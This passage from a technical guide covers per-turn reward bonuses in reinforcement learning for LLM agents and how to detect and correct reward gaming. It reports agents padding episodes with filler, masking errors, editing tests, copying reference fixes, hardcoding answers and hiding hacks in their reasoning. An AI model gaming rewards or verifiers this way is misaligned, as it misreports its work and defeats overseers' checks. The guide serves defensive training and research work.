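The methods above give every turn of an episode the same advantage. *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) introduced MT-GRPO to credit turns separately. At each turn, the trainer samples several actions from the same state and normalises their immediate rewards. A turn's advantage is the sum of these normalised rewards from that turn onwards, plus the outcome advantage, with an optional discount.

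Sampling from the same state makes the comparison fair, but it takes $G^{K-1}$ episodes for groups of size $G$ and $K$ turns, or about 3 × 10¹⁷ for groups of 4 and 30 turns. The method also requires every episode to have the same number of turns. Wei and colleagues tested it on a search task with exactly two turns. It scored 0.50 on exact match, compared with 0.33 for GRPO using the sum of the same rewards. One of those rewards depended on what the search returned, so it measured more than whether the call ran.

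Modecrua and colleagues used a form that takes less computation and compares rewards at the same turn in separate episodes. By turn 12 of a repair, one agent may be rerunning a test while another is still reading files. The agent reading files is then rewarded for a clean exit and the one running the test is marked down, although they were in different situations.

Normalising at each position cancels the size of the bonus, and the normalised values add up across turns. Suppose that at each of ten positions, three of four agents exit cleanly and one gets an error. Each clean exit gives an advantage of +0.58, so without a discount, an agent with ten clean exits has a total of +5.8 at its first turn. A successful repair adds +1.73 if only one of the four agents succeeds. Modecrua and colleagues had the reverse problem with read-only calls, where the outcome advantage outweighed the reward they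 had meant to give.

Some agents finish earlier than others, and the code can handle their missing turns in two ways. It can compare rewards for turn 20 only among the agents still running. If a single agent remains, its reward equals the mean and its advantage is 0. Alternatively, the code can enter a reward of 0 for every agent that has finished. A lone agent that runs `true` in turn 20 then gets an advantage of +1.73, however small the bonus, so training strongly reinforces filler turns after a finished repair.

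Group turn policy optimization does not match turns by position. Ding, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization*, compute the discounted sum of rewards from each turn onwards, then normalise these sums together across all turns of all episodes. This works for episodes of unequal length, but it compares early turns with late ones. Suppose every episode in a group fails after 20 turns, each of which earns 0.01 for a clean exit. The undiscounted sums fall from 0.20 in the first turn to 0.01 in the last, and the advantages from +1.65 to −1.65. These advantages depend only on a turn's position, not on which command was better. Their effects cancel on average, because the agent would have received them whatever it did in that turn, but they make the updates noisier.

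On five mathematics benchmarks, Ding and colleagues' method averaged 51.3%, against 49.8% for GRPO. Their agents had at most three turns, and the method also gave partial credit to wrong answers whose code resembled that of correct ones, so the results don't show that the normalisation caused the gain. An all-fail group has no correct code to compare with, so only their 0.1 penalty for format errors remains. If the pool contains only that group, the division magnifies the penalty as it magnified the bonuses in the first example.

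Longer episodes also contribute more values to a shared normalisation pool. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) analyses a method that copies the outcome reward to every turn before normalising. It also calls this method MT-GRPO, although the method has no per-turn rewards. With one success of 8 turns and three failures of 30 turns each, the success gets +3.35 and the failures −0.30, instead of the +1.73 and −0.58 they would get if each episode counted once. The paper also found that failed episodes can contain so many tool-call tokens that the combined credit for tool calls is negative, even for calls that worked.

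*Lean4AgenticRL* compares steps within the same stage of the work, because steps at the same position may serve unrelated purposes. This is the most sensible comparison described here, but it needs a language model to assign every step to a stage.

### Measuring the bonus's share before training

The designer already has recorded groups from measuring the all-fail share. Before training, they can add the proposed bonuses to these episodes, run them through the trainer's own advantage code, and compute

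$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{total } |A| \text{ in all-fail groups}}{\text{total } |A| \text{ in all groups}}$$

The sum should run over the tokens that enter the loss, weighted as they are in the loss, because a 30-turn failure may count for more than an 8-turn success. The table shows the check for a batch containing the two example groups, assuming episodes of equal length.

| Method | Share from the all-fail group | Share with all bonuses ÷ 100 |
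|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 49% | 49% |
| No division by the standard deviation | 25% | 0.3% |
| One standard deviation for the batch | 25% | 0.3% |
| Floor of 0.433 | 25% | 0.3% |
| Groups with identical outcomes dropped | 0% | 0% |
| Separate normalisation, bonus weight 0.1 | 9% | 9% |

Running the check three times exposes most surprises. The first run sets the bonus to zero, so the share should be 0, and any other result points to a second reward or a bug. The second run uses the planned bonus, and the third uses a hundredth of it. If the share barely changes between the second and third runs, the budget isn't controlling how much the bonus influences all-fail groups.

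The designer should compute the share batch by batch, because whole-batch normalisation and *GDPO*'s final step behave differently when a batch has no successes. Splitting the total by type of command, as Modecrua and colleagues did, also helps show how much of it falls on reading files and how much on edits and tests. The absolute advantage is only a rough measure of the update, since gradients in opposite directions can cancel and Adam rescales the remainder.

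No published threshold separates a safe share from a dangerous one. But if the designer intended the bonus as a tie-breaker and the share is 87%, the run will mostly train the agent to exit cleanly. That is acceptable only if, in the earlier test on recorded episodes, failed episodes with more clean exits came closer to a repair.

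## Detecting gaming during training and responding to it

The checks described so far use episodes recorded before training, but the policy changes once training begins. The designer then needs to know whether a rising reward comes from more repairs or only from more clean exits. *What Broke & Why* describes a reward that added points for good behaviour to points for correct answers. At training step 1,302 the total reward was still rising while accuracy fell, and only accuracy on held-out questions revealed the problem.

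### What to log

For the agent that repairs programs, the ordinary training logs contain everything in this table except the last row, which needs separate test runs.

| Measurement | Change that suggests gaming | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Average bonus and average outcome reward, plotted separately | Bonus rises and outcome reward doesn't | The agent makes fewer typing errors but can't yet repair the program |
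| Average bonus in failed episodes | Rises | Failed attempts get further than before |
| Share of commands that do nothing or repeat an earlier one | Rises | The agent rereads files after editing them |
| Share of commands that mask an error | Rises | The agent lets an optional step fail |
| Runs of the program or its tests per episode | Falls | The agent finds bugs in fewer attempts |
| Turns per episode | Rises towards the limit | The agent works more thoroughly |
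| Success on held-out tasks, scored by outcome alone | Stalls or falls | The agent has overfitted to the training tasks |

The log should record the two rewards before normalisation, because GRPO's advantages average zero in every group and a plot of them can't show either reward rising. Separating successful episodes from failed ones also helps, because filler in a successful episode is padding added to a finished repair, whereas in a failed one it may be replacing work the repair needs.

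No single row is enough to show gaming, because some of these changes also occur without a bonus. In *LEGO-RL*, Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model on software repairs with only an outcome reward. In one run, turns per episode rose from 46.6 to 83.1, and the share of episodes in which the agent reread a file after changing it rose from 73.6% to 98.1%. Success on SWE-bench Verified also rose, from 64.0% to 70.4%. A counter of repeated commands should therefore reset after each edit, or it will count this rereading as filler.

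However, the agent wasted some of the extra turns in that run. The share of test episodes in which it used up its budget by repeating itself rose from 1.6% to 5.4%.

### An invented log

This invented log is from training the repair agent with a bonus of 0.01 for each clean exit. The held-out success rates come from 500 episodes at each checkpoint.

| Invented data | Step 100 | Step 200 | Step 300 |
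|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| Outcome reward | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Bonus, all episodes | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| Bonus, failed episodes | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Bonus, successful episodes | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| Commands that do nothing or repeat | 5% | 14% | 46% |
| Commands that mask an error | 1% | 9% | 12% |
| Runs of the program or its tests | 4.1 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
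| Turns | 16 | 21 | 28 |
| Held-out success | 19% | 23% | 20% |

Between steps 200 and 300, the total reward rose by 0.09 while the outcome reward didn't change. The whole increase came from the bonus, through nine more clean exits per episode. Meanwhile, filler grew from about 3 commands per episode to about 13, which is enough to explain all nine. A designer who saw only the total reward would think that training was going well. Successful episodes contain twice as many clean exits as before, so the agent is adding filler when it succeeds as well as when it fails.

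As test runs fell, the agent's episodes became neither shorter nor more successful, which suggests that it had not become more efficient.

Between steps 100 and 200, the agent's success rate rose by 5 percentage points in training and 4 on held-out tasks. But by step 200, masked errors had already risen from 1% to 9% and the agent was running the program less often, so the gaming had begun while both success rates were still rising.

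The drop in held-out success from 23% to 20% would have been a weak reason on its own to stop at step 300, because it could be chance. With 500 episodes at each checkpoint, the difference between two scores near 20% has a standard error of about 2.6 points. The case for stopping rests on the bonus, the filler and the missing test runs, which all point to the same explanation.

### Why training success isn't enough

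A policy can keep succeeding on its training tasks while it gets worse on new ones. In *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026) compared four rewards for a 4-billion-parameter Linux security agent with up to 20 rounds per episode. All four gave 1 for success and −1 for failure, and deducted 0.05, at most once per episode, for a tool call that the harness couldn't execute. One had no bonus. The other three gave successful episodes a bonus for finishing in fewer rounds, a smaller bonus for using less time, or both.

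They trained each version for 1,000 steps and tested it every 100 steps on 100 held-out episodes.

| Reward | Best held-out success | Held-out success at step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 88% | 83% |
| With the bonus for fewer rounds | 90% | 75% |
| With the bonus for less time | 90% | 87% |
| With both bonuses | 87% | 79% |

The bonuses made little difference to the best scores, which were close together. By step 1,000, held-out success had fallen for every version while training success stayed high. The bonus for fewer rounds lowered the final score by 8 points, whether the team added it to the outcome reward alone or to the version with the time bonus. Each difference is only about one and a half standard errors, but seeing the same gap twice makes chance a less likely explanation.

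Normann and colleagues suggest that the bonus taught the agent to try familiar solutions before looking for evidence, a habit that transferred poorly to new systems. Counting filler would not have detected this, because the bonus encouraged short episodes.

The team chose its final checkpoint, from step 300, by success on held-out tasks, and kept a separate benchmark for the final evaluation. Any designer who picks checkpoints this way needs a second test set, because the best of ten noisy scores will usually be higher than the policy's true success rate.

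### What success rates conceal

Even an accurate success rate doesn't show whether the agent's individual actions have improved. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026), Zhu, Jin and colleagues compared a 4-billion-parameter model's actions before and after outcome-only training, from the same points in an episode. They used two tasks on which they could score a single action. In a coding task, unit tests scored the code at each step, and in FrozenLake, a grid puzzle, they could calculate the best move.

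The trained model chose the better action in only 46.8% of situations in the coding task and 42.8% in the puzzle. After an error the researchers inserted, it did so in 67.3% and 65.7%, respectively. Over training on the coding task, average reward per episode rose by 0.331 while average score per step fell by 0.097. Much of the gain seems to have come from recovering after mistakes. A clean-exit bonus might therefore do particular harm by steering the agent away from errors it could have learned to recover from, though the study didn't test one.

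Recovery uses up turns, so the gain depended on the turn limit. With all 10 turns on the coding task, the trained model solved 59.0% of problems at least once in eight attempts, compared with 48.3% for the untrained model. With a quarter of the turns, the trained model did worse, solving 29.2% compared with the untrained model's 34.0%.

The designer of the repair agent could therefore run the held-out tests with a limit of 8 turns as well as 30, and compare the 8-turn result with that of an outcome-only run at the same limit. A decline at the shorter limit isn't proof of gaming by itself, since it occurred here without any per-turn bonus.

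Zhu and colleagues also varied the turn limit during training. Each group received a random limit between 10% and 100% of the full number, and the prompt stated how many turns remained. On the coding task, this raised success from 29.2% to 38.1% with a quarter of the turns and from 59.0% to 61.2% with all of them. For the repair agent, the same change would leave fewer turns for filler, but it wouldn't remove the incentive to produce it.

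### Stopping, rolling back and resuming

When the log shows signs of gaming, the designer should stop the run, read some episodes, return to an earlier checkpoint, remove or change the bonus, and then resume. Choosing the stopping rule before training helps, because nobody yet has an interest in explaining the figures away. One possible rule is to stop if, since the last evaluation, the bonus has risen, held-out success hasn't, and filler or masked errors have increased. The invented run meets these conditions at step 300. More frequent evaluations might have caught the gaming sooner.

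The designer should read the failures and the successes with the highest bonuses, and compare them with episodes on the same tasks from an earlier checkpoint. This can also reveal faults outside the policy, which changing the reward would not fix. In one run by Du and colleagues, the average reward on test tasks fell from 0.556 to 0.150, but only 60 of 172 episodes had reached the verifier, because the task set-up was failing. In another, all 1,024 episodes ended after a single turn because the harness used the wrong parser for the model's tool calls.

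The right checkpoint to return to is one from before the behaviour changed, which may not be the one with the best score. In the invented log, step 200 has the highest held-out success, but the agent had already begun to mask errors by then. Step 100 is safer, even though returning to it gives up four points of apparent progress. If the trainer saved checkpoints in between, the designer can use the same measurements to find the latest one from before the change.

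The trainer should restore the optimiser along with the weights, because Adam's running averages at step 300 come partly from gradients that rewarded filler. If the trainer keeps a queue of waiting episodes or a store of past successes, it should also delete any that the later policy produced.

In the invented run, the natural choice is to remove the bonus. The agent succeeds 20% of the time at step 100, so the original reason for the bonus may no longer apply, and the designer should measure the all-fail share again.

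If most groups still provide no signal, the designer can change the bonus and repeat the tests with scripted agents. Reducing the bonus's weight is unlikely to be enough. *What Broke & Why* argues that new weights only move the problem elsewhere as long as the agent can earn points without a correct answer. It proposes awarding behaviour points only for correct answers, but that would again leave no way to rank the attempts in groups where all of them fail.

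Another option is to penalise the gaming found in the log. In *Lean4AgenticRL*, Wang and colleagues' filler penalty gives a turn either −1 or 0, so the agent can't accumulate reward by satisfying the rule. The penalty worked well against the filler its designers knew about. But penalties worked less well in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), which studied reward hacking (earning reward in ways the designer didn't intend). Penalising the hacks that a detector could find led policies to often use hacks that it couldn't.

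Most of those experiments used single-turn tasks, but the warning applies to the repair agent too. Once a measurement becomes part of the reward, the policy can learn to evade it. If the designer penalises `|| true`, for instance, a separate monitor could count commands that exit with 0 but print an error trace, and that count should stay out of the reward.

After resuming, the run should continue well past the point where gaming appeared before. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) tested its corrected rewards by training new policies on them. The rewards mostly held up, but in a glucose-monitoring simulation, performance deteriorated when training ran much longer than it had during the correction. A short trial of a new bonus can miss the same kind of failure.

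### Fading out the bonus

A designer can also plan from the start to withdraw the bonus. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (Zhao, Cao and Hu, 2026) tested this on a 9-billion-parameter agent that edited film trailers. The outcome score ran from 0 to 1, and a language model also judged every turn. The trainer normalised the outcome and turn rewards separately, then added them with a weight $\lambda$ on the turn reward. One version kept $\lambda$ at 0.5 for all 50 updates. Another kept it at 0.5 until update 20, reduced it to zero by update 30, then trained on the outcome alone.

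| Version | Outcome score | Tool calls per episode | Episodes that ran out of budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.284 | 61 | 1.5% |
| Outcome only | 0.413 | 52 | 0.3% |
| Fixed turn reward | 0.334 | 166 | 44.1% |
| Faded turn reward | 0.447 | 100 | 6.2% |

When the turn reward's weight was fixed, the turn reward kept rising after update 30 while the outcome score fell. The agent kept calling tools to gather evidence and often stopped without delivering an edit. Gradually reducing that weight prevented most of this.

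Most of the advantage over outcome-only training came from the longest type of task, where the score was 0.293, compared with 0.201 for outcome-only training. On the other three types, the averages were 0.568 and 0.559, respectively.

Zhao and colleagues chose to fade the bonus between updates 20 and 30 after seeing the curves of the fixed-weight run. A designer starting a new run doesn't have those curves and could easily fade the bonus too late. The habit of making extra tool calls also persisted after the fade. Twenty updates after its turn reward had reached zero, the agent still made nearly twice as many calls as the outcome-only one, though some of those calls may have been useful.

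The shape of the schedule also determines how long the policy trains without the bonus. *Think Outside the Policy* (2025) multiplies a bonus for certain correct answers by $1 - t/T$, where $t$ is the current step and $T$ the last one. That bonus reaches zero only when training ends, so the policy has no time to adjust to the outcome reward alone. *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* left 100 of its 300 steps without a tool-call reward.

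Gradually reducing the bonus to zero can fail under ordinary GRPO. When every attempt in a group fails, normalisation cancels the bonus's size, so the bonus keeps its full influence until it reaches zero and then loses it all at once. Zhao and colleagues avoid this by multiplying by $\lambda$ after normalising and not rescaling the advantages again.

The designer can remove the bonus once success passes a threshold instead of on a fixed date. With groups of 8 and equally hard tasks, fewer than half the groups are all-fail once success exceeds about 8%. The measured all-fail share is a better trigger because it accounts for differences in task difficulty. The rule also needs a deadline, because an agent that games the bonus may never reach the threshold. Once removed, the bonus should stay off, or the agent could earn it back by failing more often.

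### Why removing the bonus may come too late

Policy-gradient training can reinforce only the commands that the policy still tries. Suppose the agent used to run the faulty program in 90% of its episodes and now does so in 1%. If it must run the program to repair it, and succeeds in a fifth of the episodes where it runs it, its success rate has fallen from 18% to 0.2%. The share of 8-episode groups with at least one success has fallen from 80% to 1.6%.

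If the designer now removes the bonus, the other 98.4% of groups produce no reward-driven update. Filler no longer earns reward, but an attempt that contains it scores no worse than the rest of its group, so training does almost nothing to change the agent's behavior. An agent that only pads finished repairs is less of a problem because it still succeeds, but it may also keep the habit if the extra commands never make a repair fail.

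A run that collapsed for other reasons shows how a policy can get stuck. Du and colleagues trained another model with only an outcome reward, and its average number of turns per episode fell from 9 to 1 between steps 17 and 25. In one late episode, it wrote shell commands as part of its answer instead of calling the tool. Nearly every group then failed, so the update came mainly from the term that holds the policy near its starting point. The agent had not recovered when the team ended the run a few steps later. An average close to one turn per episode is therefore a reason to stop a run immediately.

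Rolling back can also fail if successes are too rare. The models in *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) solved tasks legitimately for a period, then returned to reward hacking. They returned to it sooner when the researchers let fewer correct solutions contribute to each update. Easier tasks prevented the return in one model, but another model, which solved fewer of them, still went back to hacking. Adding easier tasks after a rollback may therefore matter as much as changing the bonus.

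No published experiment seems to have tested whether a policy that already games a per-turn bonus recovers once the bonus is removed. Zhao and colleagues began fading out their bonus before the outcome score declined, so their result concerns prevention. A team with a gamed run could test recovery with little compute by resuming training without the bonus from both the gamed checkpoint and one saved before the gaming began, then comparing success on held-out tasks after the same number of steps. If the team no longer has a checkpoint from before the gaming, another supervised warm start may help, because it can teach useful commands that the policy no longer samples.

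### When the agent fools the verifier

Removing the bonus doesn't help if the agent can also earn the outcome reward without repairing the program. For example, a test process might exit with status 0 before running its checks, and a verifier that reads only the exit status would record a success. Held-out success would also rise if the same verifier scored it, and most of the log would look normal.

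In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with a verifier that had this weakness and two others. The models had learned about the weaknesses from their prompts or from documents in earlier training, so the results don't show how often a model would discover them unaided. When the prompt described the weaknesses, the pass rate on this verifier rose during training, while the pass rate on a stricter one stayed near zero.

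The stricter verifier ran each solution in a separate process and compared the values it returned with the expected ones, so a program that ended early failed. The team used it only for auditing, not for the reward. A designer can run a similar check on a sample of episodes and plot its pass rate alongside the pass rate used for the reward. A widening gap is a reason to stop the run even if the bonus looks harmless.

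Both Qwen models also gamed the stricter verifier, passing some of its tests mainly by writing the expected answers into their code. This worked because the verifier used the same test cases, so a second verifier should include new inputs. Reading the agent's reasoning can't replace these tests, because after training on the documents, two of the four models hid or disguised nearly all their confirmed hacks in their reasoning, and the other two did so in about 30% of cases.

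Agents also find ways around a verifier in ordinary repair tasks. Du and colleagues measured these problems before adding defences, but they give no figure for test processes that end early.

| Problem | Incidence | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reads the repository's history, which may contain the fix | 4.6% to 20.5% | Hide the history until the episode ends |
| Agent edits the test files | 2.4% to 19.4% | Withhold the tests and undo any edits to them |
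| Agent downloads the reference fix | 1.9% | Restrict network access from outside the agent's control |
| Verifier applies the reference fix itself | 2.5% | Remove the affected tasks |

A designer can also plant a decoy. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) puts the reference solution and tests for 89 terminal tasks in a folder labelled as administrative, and uses a file monitor to record every access. Across five finished models and five sets of instructions, agents opened the planted files in 359 of 2,183 completed runs (16.4%). This is a lower bound on hacking, because the monitor can't detect other methods.

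With no warning, the rates ranged from 22.7% to 47.7%. A general instruction to avoid unintended solutions lowered them to between 11.8% and 25.0% for four models, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose from 47.7% to 59.8%. In the runs with that instruction, half the first accesses came in the first quarter of the episode, so reading only the end of an episode can miss them.

For the repair agent, the decoy belongs in the held-out containers, because in training it would let the policy earn the outcome reward by copying the solution. Accesses also need to be interpreted, since one agent in the study opened the tests and then told the user it had.

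### Whether gaming spreads to other behaviour

An agent trained to game its reward may also misbehave in other ways. Hu and colleagues based their training on a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, which found that reinforcement learning can bring out reward hacking that a model already knows how to do. Hu and colleagues report that some models in that study also showed misaligned reasoning before giving final answers that looked safe.

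*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) compares training that rewards hacking with standard training on coding tasks, using two models with different character training. On problems whose tests contradict the instructions, one model hacked 52% of the time after training that rewarded hacking and 0.5% after standard training, while the other hacked 13% and 6.4% of the time. But standard training raised the rate of lying on a separate honesty test, from 18.6% to 25.2% in one model and from 18.2% to 22.7% in the other.

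The agents in these experiments defeat the whole test, a much more serious fault than running `ls` for an extra 0.01. None of the experiments shows that farming a minor bonus leads to lying or other misconduct. Standard training can also change honesty scores, so a designer who wants to check for such an effect should give the same honesty test to the shaped agent and to one trained on outcomes alone.
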